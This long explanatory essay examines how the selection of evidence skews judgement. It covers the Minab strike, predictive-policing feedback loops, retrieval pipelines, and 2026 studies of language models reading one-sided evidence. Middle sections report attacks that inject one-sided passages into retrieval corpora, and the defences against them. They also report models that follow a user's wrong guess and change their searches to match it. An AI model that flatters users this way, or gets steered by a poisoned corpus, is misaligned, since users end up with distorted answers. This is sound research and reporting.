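The Pentagon had once employed people to find such buildings. In late 2022, at Congress's direction, it created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose work included updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship. A wider programme begun the same year called for the military to map where civilians were before it attacked. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025. Hegseth cut the centre's staff, and its work on the no-strike lists stopped, according to Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that at Central Command, which ran the war, the team responsible for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten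 people to one.

One former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of these changes. The cuts cannot explain the whole error, because the record had already been wrong for years, and Bryant himself says the no-strike list was known to be out of date when he worked there. The centre had existed for about two years without correcting the Minab entry. But the cuts removed people whose job was to check whether buildings thought to be military still were, shortly before the military needed to check thousands of them.

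### What Central Command changed

Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises that report, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

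Comparing a record with recent images and public sources is the check that would most obviously have caught the Minab error, but it has two weaknesses. The target platform already displayed warnings in February, and commanders went ahead anyway, so more warnings will help only if someone has to act on them. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. An analyst who uses it to discover that a barracks is now a clinic must still get the correction into the database, or the next person to open the record will see the old label. The 2019 discovery appears to have been lost this way.

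Lessons from the strike have spread slowly too. After a notable strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The last is a full review of the intelligence, usually by the DIA. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that the first two stages were complete within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. An official told Cohen that the separate Pentagon inquiry was meant to replace it. Other sources said the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, though commanders still launching strikes could have used it.

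Cohen's sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage review by the DIA contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Hegseth later fired the agency's director. If that was the motive, the leaders were avoiding evidence because of what it might show, but this concerns the investigation and does not explain why the missiles hit the school. The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April and were still unpublished in late October.

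### When a record decides where people look

At Minab, an old judgement persisted because nobody updated it. A stored judgement can also grow stronger if it determines where people look and they add what they find to the same record. Engineers call this a feedback loop, and researchers have studied it most closely in predictive policing, the use of past crime records to forecast where crime will happen.

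Police record a crime when a victim reports it or when an officer discovers it. Drug offences are mostly discovered by officers, so a map of drug arrests partly shows where officers have been. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and the city's population. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods with mostly non-white and low-income residents.

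Lum and Isaac then ran the arrest records through a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that divides a city into small squares and picks which ones to patrol each day. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the neighbourhoods that already had the most arrests. It would have directed policing at black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in the chosen squares by 20%, the algorithm's forecasts for those squares rose further.

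This was a simulation, and Oakland's police were not using the program. Surveys of drug use also miss part of what police respond to, such as street dealing. PredPol's makers said their product relied on crimes reported by victims, such as burglary, not on drug arrests. With that answer they accepted the main point, that forecasts based on what officers discover will tend to repeat the pattern of past patrols.

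### Two districts with equal crime

Danielle Ensign and four co-authors modelled the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They used an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the crime record, so each crime recorded in a district makes the police more likely to patrol there again.

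Suppose North and South have exactly the same amount of crime, and a patrol finds one offence a day wherever it goes. The urn starts with one ball for each. One possible run goes like this:

| Day | Patrol goes to | North's record | South's record | Chance that the next patrol goes North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | North | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | North | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | South | 3 | 2 | 60% |
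| 4 | North | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | North | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 6 | North | 6 | 2 | 75% |

After six days, North appears to have three times as much crime as South. The first draw was equally likely to pick either district, and each later draw was more likely to pick the one with more recorded crime.

Runs like this are common. After 98 days the urn holds 100 balls, and every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so there is about an even chance that one district has at least three times as many recorded crimes as the other. If the police had tossed a coin every morning instead, the chance of such a gap would have been less than one in a million. More data does not fix the problem, because each district's share stabilises as the urn fills, but it can stabilise at any value. An analyst would see a long, stable record that seemed to show North was the more dangerous district.

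Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime even slightly more often in North, its share of the record eventually approaches 100%. That share rises faster if a program always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crimes. Starting from eleven recorded crimes in North and ten in the other district, the program would patrol North every day, and after 100 days the record would show 111 crimes in North and 10 in the other district.

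The proposed correction counts a discovery less often in places where the police were more likely to look. A crime found in North adds a ball only with a probability equal to South's share of the urn, and a crime found in South adds one with a probability equal to North's share. When North has 75% of the balls, it gets 75% of the patrols, but only 25% of its discoveries count, so it gains an average of 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19 balls a day. South gains the same amount, 0.25 × 0.75. Equal additions pull the shares back towards 50–50, and if the districts' crime rates differ, the urn converges on the true ratio between them. An analyst who divided sightings of lorries at an Iraqi depot by the number of photographs would have made the same kind of correction.

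The correction works only if someone knows how likely the police were to look in each place. Old arrest records rarely include that, and no weighting can recover crimes from a district that officers never visited. Ensign and colleagues also found that adding crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it unless the correction is also applied.

An intelligence service could create a similar loop by filing AI-written assessments in the corpus that its AI system searches. An assessment that an attack is likely could then support the next assessment, and a question about attacks would tend to retrieve both. The service could prevent this by keeping the system's output out of the corpus, or by labelling it so that nobody counts it as a source.

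### What became of predictive policing

The best field evidence on bias in arrests is more favourable to the software than the simulations are. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which officers received maps from the algorithm on some days and from human crime analysts on others. The proportions of arrests by racial group did not differ significantly between the two. Some caution is needed because Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. Human analysts also work from the same crime records, so their maps could contain the same bias, which the comparison would not reveal.

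Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost, and Santa Cruz, whose police had been early users, banned predictive policing two months later. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The news site The Markup checked 23,631 of its 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and reported in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) that fewer than 100 matched a crime that police later recorded in the predicted category. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, took over some of its engineers and technology.

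Other products have continued to forecast crime. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, the kind Lum and Isaac tested.

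## How a retrieval system decides what the model reads

Predictive policing programs choose a few squares on a city map to patrol. Similarly, each time someone asks a question, a retrieval system chooses the handful of passages the language model will read from a corpus that may hold millions.

Suppose the invented ministry stops choosing reports by hand and installs such a system. An official asks, "What signs are there that the neighbour is preparing to attack?" The report that the army has sent conscripts home for the harvest could drop out at any of seven points.

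1. Admission to the corpus. If an agricultural attaché wrote the report and the corpus holds only the defence ministry's files, no search will find it. Senior managers usually decide what goes in, along with the offices that own the files and may refuse to share them.
2. Access permissions. The software hides documents that the official has no clearance to read. Security officers and the office that wrote the report set these limits, often for good reasons such as protecting an agent. But two officials can get different answers to the same question, and neither may see any notice that the software hid something.
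3. Splitting into passages. Software cuts long documents into pieces, often of a few hundred words. A report might describe tanks on its first page and explain on its fourth that the army holds this exercise every autumn. A search can then return the first page without the fourth. Engineers choose the length of the pieces or keep the supplier's default.
4. Embedding. A neural network called an embedder converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, but an embedder may place the harvest report closer to farming than to armies. Engineers choose the embedder, which often comes from an outside company.
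5. The wording of the query. The embedder converts the question into a vector too. The official controls the wording, unless a language model rewrites the question before the search.
6. Ranking. The software sorts the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's. Engineers can add other rules, such as favouring recent reports or trusted sources. A rule that favours trusted sources could bring back the selection rule that the ministry's officials applied by hand.
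7. The cut-off. Only the top few passages, often five or ten, go to the model. Engineers set this number, partly to save time and money.

Some systems then cut the retrieved passages further. *CURATOR* (Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah, 2026) describes software that scores each sentence and table cell in those passages and keeps the best ones that fit within a limit, which was 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) in one test. The paper points out that a sentence can look irrelevant by itself and matter only in combination with another. For instance, a sentence about railway bookings means little until the reader knows that the trains will take the tanks home.

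When officials picked the twelve reports by hand, the minister could at least have asked them what they left out. With a retrieval system, managers, security officers, engineers, a supplier and the user each control part of the selection, and probably none of them knows what the others' choices removed.

### A balanced corpus and a one-sided top five

Suppose the corpus holds ten relevant passages, five with evidence for an attack and five with evidence against one. Real vectors are too long to work through by hand, so suppose this embedder produces only two numbers for each text. The first is higher the more the text is about the neighbour's army. The second is positive for the language of attack and negative for the language of routine.

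The software scores a passage against a question by multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers and adding the results. The most similar texts score close to 1. The neutral question "What is the neighbour's army doing this autumn?" has the vector (1, 0). The official's question about signs of an attack has the vector (0.8, 0.6), because it already contains the language of attack. The harvest report, at (0.83, −0.56), scores 0.83 against the neutral question and 0.83 × 0.8 − 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.33 against the official's.

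| Passage | Vector | Score for the neutral question | Score for the official's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks move towards the border | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | **1.00** |
| Army builds a field hospital | (0.87, 0.49) | **0.87** | **0.99** |
| Ammunition reaches forward units | (0.66, 0.75) | 0.66 | **0.98** |
| Fuel depots fill up | (0.94, 0.34) | **0.94** | **0.96** |
| General gives an angry speech | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | **0.92** |
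| Army holds its yearly exercise | (0.97, −0.24) | **0.97** | 0.63 |
| Trains booked to take tanks back | (0.91, −0.41) | **0.91** | 0.48 |
| Conscripts go home for the harvest | (0.83, −0.56) | **0.83** | 0.33 |
| No call-up of reservists | (0.71, −0.70) | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Officers take their usual holidays | (0.57, −0.82) | 0.57 | −0.04 |

Bold marks the five passages that reach the model for each question. The neutral question retrieves two that point towards an attack and three that point away, while the official's question retrieves all five that point towards one. Suppose each passage has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 0.67, as in the earlier example of twenty reports. A reader who starts with a 0.5 probability of an attack and treats the official's five passages as the whole record reaches 0.88. Reading all ten would leave the reader at 0.5.

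The software worked normally. It measures how closely a document resembles the question, so when the official asked for signs of an attack, it returned five. It left out the harvest report, which bears on whether an attack is coming but doesn't resemble the question.

A cut-off of ten would have returned every passage. But if the corpus held fifty passages on each side, scattered the same way, a cut-off of ten would only add five more signs of an attack. A second search, for signs of an ordinary autumn, would help more. With a query vector of (0.8, −0.6), it returns exactly the five passages that the first search missed.

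Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested a blunter kind of leading question on language models that run their own searches. They generated fictional collections of 19 to 29 very short documents, with balanced sets supporting a right and a wrong answer. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In another, the user also said they believed the wrong answer but were unsure, and asked the model to check.

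Naming the wrong answer cut accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both OpenAI models. Their searches changed, and the share of trials in which the results included any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 points for Luna and 41 for Sol. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss. Four other models lost between 15 and 34 points, mainly because their searches found documents opposing the wrong answer, but the models did not open them, or opened them and still answered wrongly.

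Luna and Sol therefore combined two faults, flattery and selection. The user's guess changed the search, which changed the documents the model read. The ministry could miss this if it tested for flattery by giving the model the same reports with a neutral question, because that test holds the documents fixed. But keyword matching in Xiao and Yu's search tool may explain the result, since a query that repeated the wrong name would bring up documents containing that name even if the model didn't favour it.

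Telling the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped Luna, Sol and a Chinese model, Qwen3-Next, which gained 23 points. Given the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened the opposing documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

### Bias in the embedder

Even a neutrally worded question can return lopsided results. Developers usually build embedders from language models that have already learned many facts, and some of that knowledge affects the search. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a search for George Washington's siblings. A sentence that names a famous sibling should score the same as one that names an obscure sibling.

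Researchers tested eight retrievers on 1,000 facts each, using pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer. For each pair, they measured how much more probable one answer was than the other under the retriever's underlying language model, and how much higher the retriever scored the sentence containing that answer. The two measures were positively correlated for every retriever, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. In a harder test, one sentence answered the question with a less expected name, and the other contained the expected name but was about something else. The correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for all eight retrievers.

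These correlations are modest and come from artificial one-sentence passages, and Avigad and colleagues chose only facts for which the model already rated the standard answer higher. Real documents are longer and give a retriever more to match. Still, the result suggests that an embedder can introduce a prior that nobody in the institution holds. Avigad and colleagues warn that the embedder could return outdated answers. For example, an analyst who asks what a building is used for might get old passages that call it a barracks ahead of a new one that calls it a school.

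The embedder's bias also combines with those of the corpus and the language model. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured all three using questions that have acceptable answers on either side, such as a request to name a famous athlete or a choice between a liberal and a conservative statement on gun control. Gender scores ran from −1, when every document or answer was about men, to 1, when every one was about women, and political scores ran from −1 for all liberal to 1 for all conservative.

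The biases did not simply add up. Llama 8B scored −0.52 on gender by itself and −0.62 with retrieval, but its political score shrank from −0.85 to −0.50. To find a pattern, Kim and colleagues retrained one small embedder in 120 different ways, then connected 40 of the results to each of six language models, making 240 systems. A straight line fitted the results well:

*bias of the answers = sensitivity × bias of the embedder + bias of the model alone + noise*

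Sensitivity is how much the bias of the answers changes per unit of change in the embedder's bias. For example, if a model has a bias of −0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.6, an embedder with a bias of 0.5 cancels the model's bias, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A neutral embedder would leave the answers with a bias of −0.3.

An embedder with a bias of between 0.32 and 0.38 towards women reduced the gender bias in all six models' answers to about zero. The embedder had 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while one of the models had 405 billion. Political bias was harder to offset. The models were less sensitive to the embedder's political bias, and their sensitivity varied more, so the required embedder bias ranged from −0.22 to 0.53. The correction was impossible for some other models because they had low sensitivity and a strong bias of their own.

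Kim and colleagues also varied the mix of documents in two small corpora. With both the original and the corrected embedder, the bias of the answers rose linearly with the bias of the corpus. This pattern did not hold for an embedder that they had retrained too heavily. The correction still worked when the mix was slightly uneven.

Their systems retrieved only one document per question, whereas most retrieve several. A bigger obstacle for an intelligence service is that nobody knows the right split for reports on whether a neighbour will attack. An even split is a reasonable target when the user asks for a famous athlete, but an embedder tuned to return equal numbers of reports on each side could hide the fact that most of the reports point one way.

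### Changing the documents

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) asked models the same questions while changing the collection from which text was retrieved. They gathered 66,695 sentences about gender, age, race and religion, most of them in pairs that stated a stereotype and its reverse. The questions gave too little information to settle the answer. For example, one question described a man and a woman who were late for a meeting and asked which was the secretary, and the right answer was "unknown".

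On a scale where zero means no bias and positive scores favour the historically advantaged group, GPT-3.5 scored 5.2 for gender without retrieval. With ten retrieved sentences per question, it scored 14.5 when the collection held only stereotypes, 11.3 with the full collection and 4.5 with only the reversed sentences. For race, it scored 10.0 without retrieval and 25.0, 16.6 and 6.5 with the same three collections. For age, however, retrieval lowered the score from 41.8 even when every sentence was a stereotype.

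The choice of retriever also mattered. From the same collection, stereotypes made up 46% of what the keyword retriever BM25 returned and 59% of what the embedding-based retriever Contriever returned. Yet three of the five models gave their most biased answers with BM25, so the share of stereotypes among the retrieved documents is a poor guide to how biased the answers will be. Bias jumped with the first few documents retrieved but sometimes began to fall after five or more, especially for a larger model. Zhang and colleagues used models that are now old, and newer ones may resist stereotypes better.

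A stereotype can be challenged as a claim, which is harder to do with a passage that is true but favours one side. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) studied what happens when someone adds such passages to the collection a system searches. The main collection held 4,662 Wikipedia pages relevant to 452 open-ended questions, and the system retrieved five passages per question. When one one-sided passage was added for a question, it filled about a fifth of the top five places on average. When five were added, they filled 92% to 93%, and the share held by relevant original pages fell from 64% to about 6%.

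The models' answers shifted toward the views in the passages, even though the prompt told the models to think critically. Wu and Saxena score a text by where it falls on a line between opposing views, and they compare any shift with the answers' usual distance from the midpoint. Adding five passages moved the answers of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 125% of that distance in one direction and 203% in the other. The answers of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, moved by 115% and 185%.

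In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that much smaller additions have an effect. They used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and scored answers from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour). When the added documents made up 6.4% of the material for or against a topic, the average score moved to 0.12 or −0.13, depending on which side the documents favoured. At 18.9%, it moved to 0.37 or −0.33, although fewer than two of the five retrieved passages came from the added set.

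### Why fact-checking does not catch it

A set of passages can be one-sided even when every statement in it is true. The fault is in the share of passages each side gets, so fact-checking the passages one by one won't detect it.

Wu and Saxena ran an automated checker, WikiCheck, on each sentence of the added, one-sided passages and the ordinary ones. It could not verify about 70% of the sentences in either kind. Of the rest, it rated 73% to 79% as supported in the added passages but only 63% in the ordinary ones, so filtering by its verdicts would have favoured the one-sided material. Yang and colleagues note that faithfulness scores also fail to detect the fault.

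The defences that worked examined the passages as a group. Wu and Saxena's BiasDef retrieves a larger pool of candidates, places them on a line between opposing views, and removes any cluster that matches the question unusually closely and falls at one end of that line. Compared with no defence, it cut the shift in the DeepSeek model's answers by a factor of 8.8. It also removed some useful material, lowering the relevant share of the top five passages from 64% to 56% when nothing had been added to the corpus.

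Yang and colleagues used a quota instead. A small classifier labels each candidate passage, and the system gives the model two in favour, two against and one neutral. With the largest additions on the favourable side, the quota cut the average score from 0.37 to 0.15, and the quota combined with an instruction to weigh both sides cut it to 0.02. The instruction alone cut it only to 0.26, because a prompt cannot supply passages that the search left out.

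Neither defence suits the ministry well. BiasDef looks for a cluster that stands out from a mixed set. If managers had admitted mostly alarming reports for ten years, most of the corpus would be alarming, and probably nothing would stand out. The quota returns two passages on each side whether the corpus holds thirty of each or fifty-eight of one and two of the other. That may be fair for a debate about gun control, but it would hide a real imbalance in the evidence about an army.

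### Agents that search many times

A research agent writes its own queries and searches several times, so it could in principle recover from a bad first question. The 2026 experiments suggest that further searching widens the range of evidence, but that what the agent reads first influences where it looks next.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured both effects by fixing the set of available documents in advance. Two small models researched 200 medical questions, each with about sixteen available studies, and opened one study per search. The researchers scored each study's result from −1 to 1 and measured error as the difference between the average score of the studies a model had read and the average of all those available. The typical error fell from about 0.36 after one search to 0.17 after four. But even after four searches, putting the supporting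 studies first in the results instead of the opposing ones changed the average score of what the models read by about 0.24.

They also ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debating questions, with the same documents in two different orders. Both runs in each pair began with the same query. By the fourth search, the two runs were issuing different queries in 64% of pairs and had read different sequences of documents in 75%. After two searches, the documents an agent had read leaned differently from the full set in 49% of runs, though the agent could still cite each one correctly in its report.

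Xiao and Yu found a similar effect when they swapped two documents on the first page of results, so that the one supporting the wrong answer came first. Nine of the ten models then gave the wrong answer 8 to 66 percentage points more often. When the models received the full text of all the evidence at once, without searching, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two conditions also differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that early results have more influence when a model has to choose what to open.

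In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues examined failed searches on sets of 300 problems and found that later searches tended to reinforce the direction the agent had first chosen. How much this matters depends on the task. On BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts, about 78% of failures began with a mistake in early exploration. On GAIA, a more general test for AI assistants, the figure was about 6%, and most failures came later, when the agent put its findings together.

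Their remedy is to write down several hypotheses before committing to one, search for evidence on each separately, and compare the results. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60%. Running five ordinary searches independently and keeping the most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain came from running several independent searches. The pattern was similar on FutureX, a forecasting test that is closer to intelligence work, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 44.7 with one search, 52.2 with five independent searches and 53.9 with separate hypotheses.

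A ministry could run its question this way, with one branch looking for signs of an attack and another for signs of an ordinary autumn. That would correct for the official's wording and much of the effect of ranking. Every branch would still search the same documents under the same permissions, so none would find the attaché's report on harvest leave if nobody had added it to the corpus.

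## Whether models notice missing or one-sided evidence

Even if nobody had added the attaché's report on harvest leave to the corpus, an AI system could in principle suspect that something was missing. It would need three abilities to act on that suspicion. It would have to notice a gap, for instance that the twelve reports contain nothing about whether soldiers are on leave. It would have to recognise that the set is one-sided, since all twelve reports point towards an attack. It would also have to change its conclusion by the right amount, like the reader who knew the selection rule and put the probability of a claim at 0.63 instead of 0.92. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

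### Finding what is missing from a known source

In the easiest version of the task, the model gets both the complete document and the incomplete one. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* with poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. They deleted about a tenth of the lines and asked fourteen models, all released by spring 2025, to list the missing ones. The score, out of 100, falls when a model overlooks a deleted line or lists one that is still there.

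The best average was 71, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no model scored above 40 on the computer code. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. They were much better at finding additions. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 33 on lines deleted from poems, but it found nearly all the lines from Harry Potter that were inserted into the poems.

A model that can run code can write a short program that compares two texts without error, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current system could do with the right tools. The gap between additions and deletions is more informative. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each position in a text draw information from the other positions most relevant to it. Fu and colleagues suggest that a deleted line leaves no position to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The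 average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 67 to 83, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40 to 62. These gains fit the explanation, though a marker that shows where to look would help any reader.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar difference in a more practical task. Some clinics use AI to write notes of medical consultations, and developers often check these notes with an LLM judge, a second model that compares each note with the transcript. The researchers built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs they removed a fact that the transcript established, and in 202 they added or altered something.

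Eight versions of a judge, all using the same OpenAI model, compared correct notes with faulty ones. When the faulty note had added or altered content, they ranked the correct note higher 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it had an omission, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. In real use a judge sees only one note, and the results were worse when the judges were tested that way. The judge that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones.

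Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and letting software rewrite the prompt did not produce a usable judge. The researchers got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version of this procedure caught 24.6% of omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the first version disagreed with the best ordinary judge, without knowing which judge had given which answer, and agreed with the first version on all ten. The physician was one of the paper's authors, and the ten notes were a small sample of the disagreements.

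The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary judges, which had to answer briefly and without a reasoning step to match the cost of such checks in practice. The single-prompt version worked only when it was allowed to reason, and it still missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. People may not have special difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

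### When there is no source to compare with

In both experiments the model had the complete original. The ministry's system has only the twelve reports, so it cannot list what the other forty-eight contain. It could use general knowledge to list what it would expect if no attack were coming, such as soldiers on leave, trains booked for the return journey and no call-up of reservists, and then check whether the reports mention each item. That would turn a vague question about gaps into specific ones, as the checklist did for medical notes, but neither team tested it. Even if it worked, the minister would learn which questions the twelve reports leave open but would still not know what is in the missing reports.

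Older models showed little sign of noticing when evidence was missing and nothing marked the gap. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, removed about half the sentences from passages that supported the right answer to a question. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97% to 77%, but its average stated confidence fell only from 99% to 96%. On science questions, its accuracy fell from 92% to 82% and its confidence from 99% to 95%. Labs have since replaced GPT-4o several times, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest.

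### Reading one side of an argument

On matters of opinion, the mix of documents often decides a model's answer. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used 107 public controversies from a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica and worded each question neutrally. They added published arguments to the prompt, either all on one side, three to one, or evenly balanced. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues split evenly when the prompt included no arguments. With only arguments for removal, it supported removal in every trial, and with only arguments against, it opposed removal in 97% of trials.

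A single dissenting document can undo much of this effect. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, its answers opposed the law in every trial. With one favourable argument among the unfavourable ones, they did so in only 6.7% of trials. For eight of the nine models, a single argument shifted answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. If the ministry's officials had included the harvest report with the other twelve, the assessment might have been very different.

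Without documents, Claude Opus 4 often declined to take sides on divisive political questions, for example in 83% of trials on gun control. It stopped declining once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

Triedman and Shmatikov did not ask the models whether a set was one-sided, so these results do not prove that the models failed to notice. A shift is not always a mistake, because a reader with no reason to suspect that the evidence was selected should move towards it. On many issues, the models kept their original position whatever they read.

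*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models could recognize which side a document supports, using about nine web documents for each of 1,635 yes-or-no questions. The models detected a conflict between documents about 90% of the time and labelled 76% of documents correctly, but their labels were least accurate in highly one-sided sets, which matter most here.

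Repetition influenced models more than it should have. Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer, using either distinct documents or rewordings of a single document. All four models changed their answer more often after reading the rewordings. Qwen3-32B changed its answer on 74% of questions with rewordings and 67% with distinct documents. For a Gemini 2.5 model, the figures were 76% and 64%. The effect was weaker when the prompt already contained one document on each side. Asking a model what persuaded it was also unreliable. Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the document whose removal would most change its answer on only 26% of questions.

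Newer models vary widely in whether they take into account that reports share an origin. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 fictional scenarios with conflicting reports and varied one feature at a time, such as whether the reports were independent or which source had the better track record. On the most tightly controlled scenarios, changing whether the reports were independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol may have shifted so little because it follows track records strictly. It switched sides every time the two sources swapped track records, which leaves little room for it to respond to anything else.

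A model could identify the better source without using that information. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the sources' track records had no effect on its choices. Instructions can narrow this gap. Two other Qwen models responded more strongly to track records, by 39 and 47 percentage points, when given an explicit rule for weighing evidence than when given the same evidence as a structured record without the rule.

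### Listing the counterevidence and ruling against it

The same gap between seeing evidence and using it appears when models have to give a verdict on mixed evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested models on 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset that labels the evidence for each as conflicting. The models could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail, gave three worked examples of it and told the models not to force a mixed case into one direction. Four models available in 2026 still often chose a side. Mistral Small 4 did so on 21% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 30%, and gpt-oss-120b on 48%. When the prompt only named the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

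Xu then had the models list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. This reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models, partly because they also began to call some one-sided evidence conflicting. Of the 27 one-sided verdicts that GPT-5.6 Terra still gave on conflicting claims, 18 contradicted evidence it had just listed. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of 33 cases. The two open-weight models did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

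Some of these verdicts may be defensible. One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The combined vote of three older models was "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96, and many people would agree with that verdict. Xu relies on the dataset's labels without having had people confirm them independently. The models also ran with little or no reasoning.

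On 35 claims that the dataset labels as having too little evidence to decide, the four models gave a definite verdict 9% to 29% of the time. When Xu showed them the same evidence again and asked whether it contained material support for both sides, they rarely answered yes. The models could therefore distinguish thin evidence from mixed evidence, but they sometimes chose a side anyway.

### How far models discount what they already know

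An AI system can also detect signs that documents were selected when they conflict with what the model learned in training. For example, it may have learned that a particular army holds an exercise every autumn. That information makes the model's conclusion more cautious only if the model still gives it enough weight after receiving the documents.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this weight. They first recorded how probable a model considered each possible answer to a problem. Then they showed it a proposed answer, as a message from a user or the output of a tool such as a calculator, and recorded the probabilities again. Their model of the change, put in terms of odds, is:

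*odds after the evidence = (odds before the evidence)ʷ × strength of the evidence*

The exponent *w* is the weight a model gives its prior beliefs. Bayes' rule requires *w* to be 1. On arithmetic problems, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65 for nine models, so every model gave its prior beliefs too little weight. The models gave them even less weight when a tool proposed the answer than when a user did.

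In an invented example, a model gives an answer odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1, and then receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Under Bayes' rule the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. With *w* at 0.4, the starting odds move towards even, from 0.11 to 0.42. Multiplying by 4 then gives odds of 1.66, a probability of 0.62, so the model favours an answer it should still doubt.

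In logic puzzles, some models also adopted wrong solutions that they had correctly rejected in a separate test, doing so 93% to 100% of the time. Models were most likely to adopt errors they were already prone to make. If that holds for documents, a model trained largely on one government's press could be especially easy to mislead with that government's reports.

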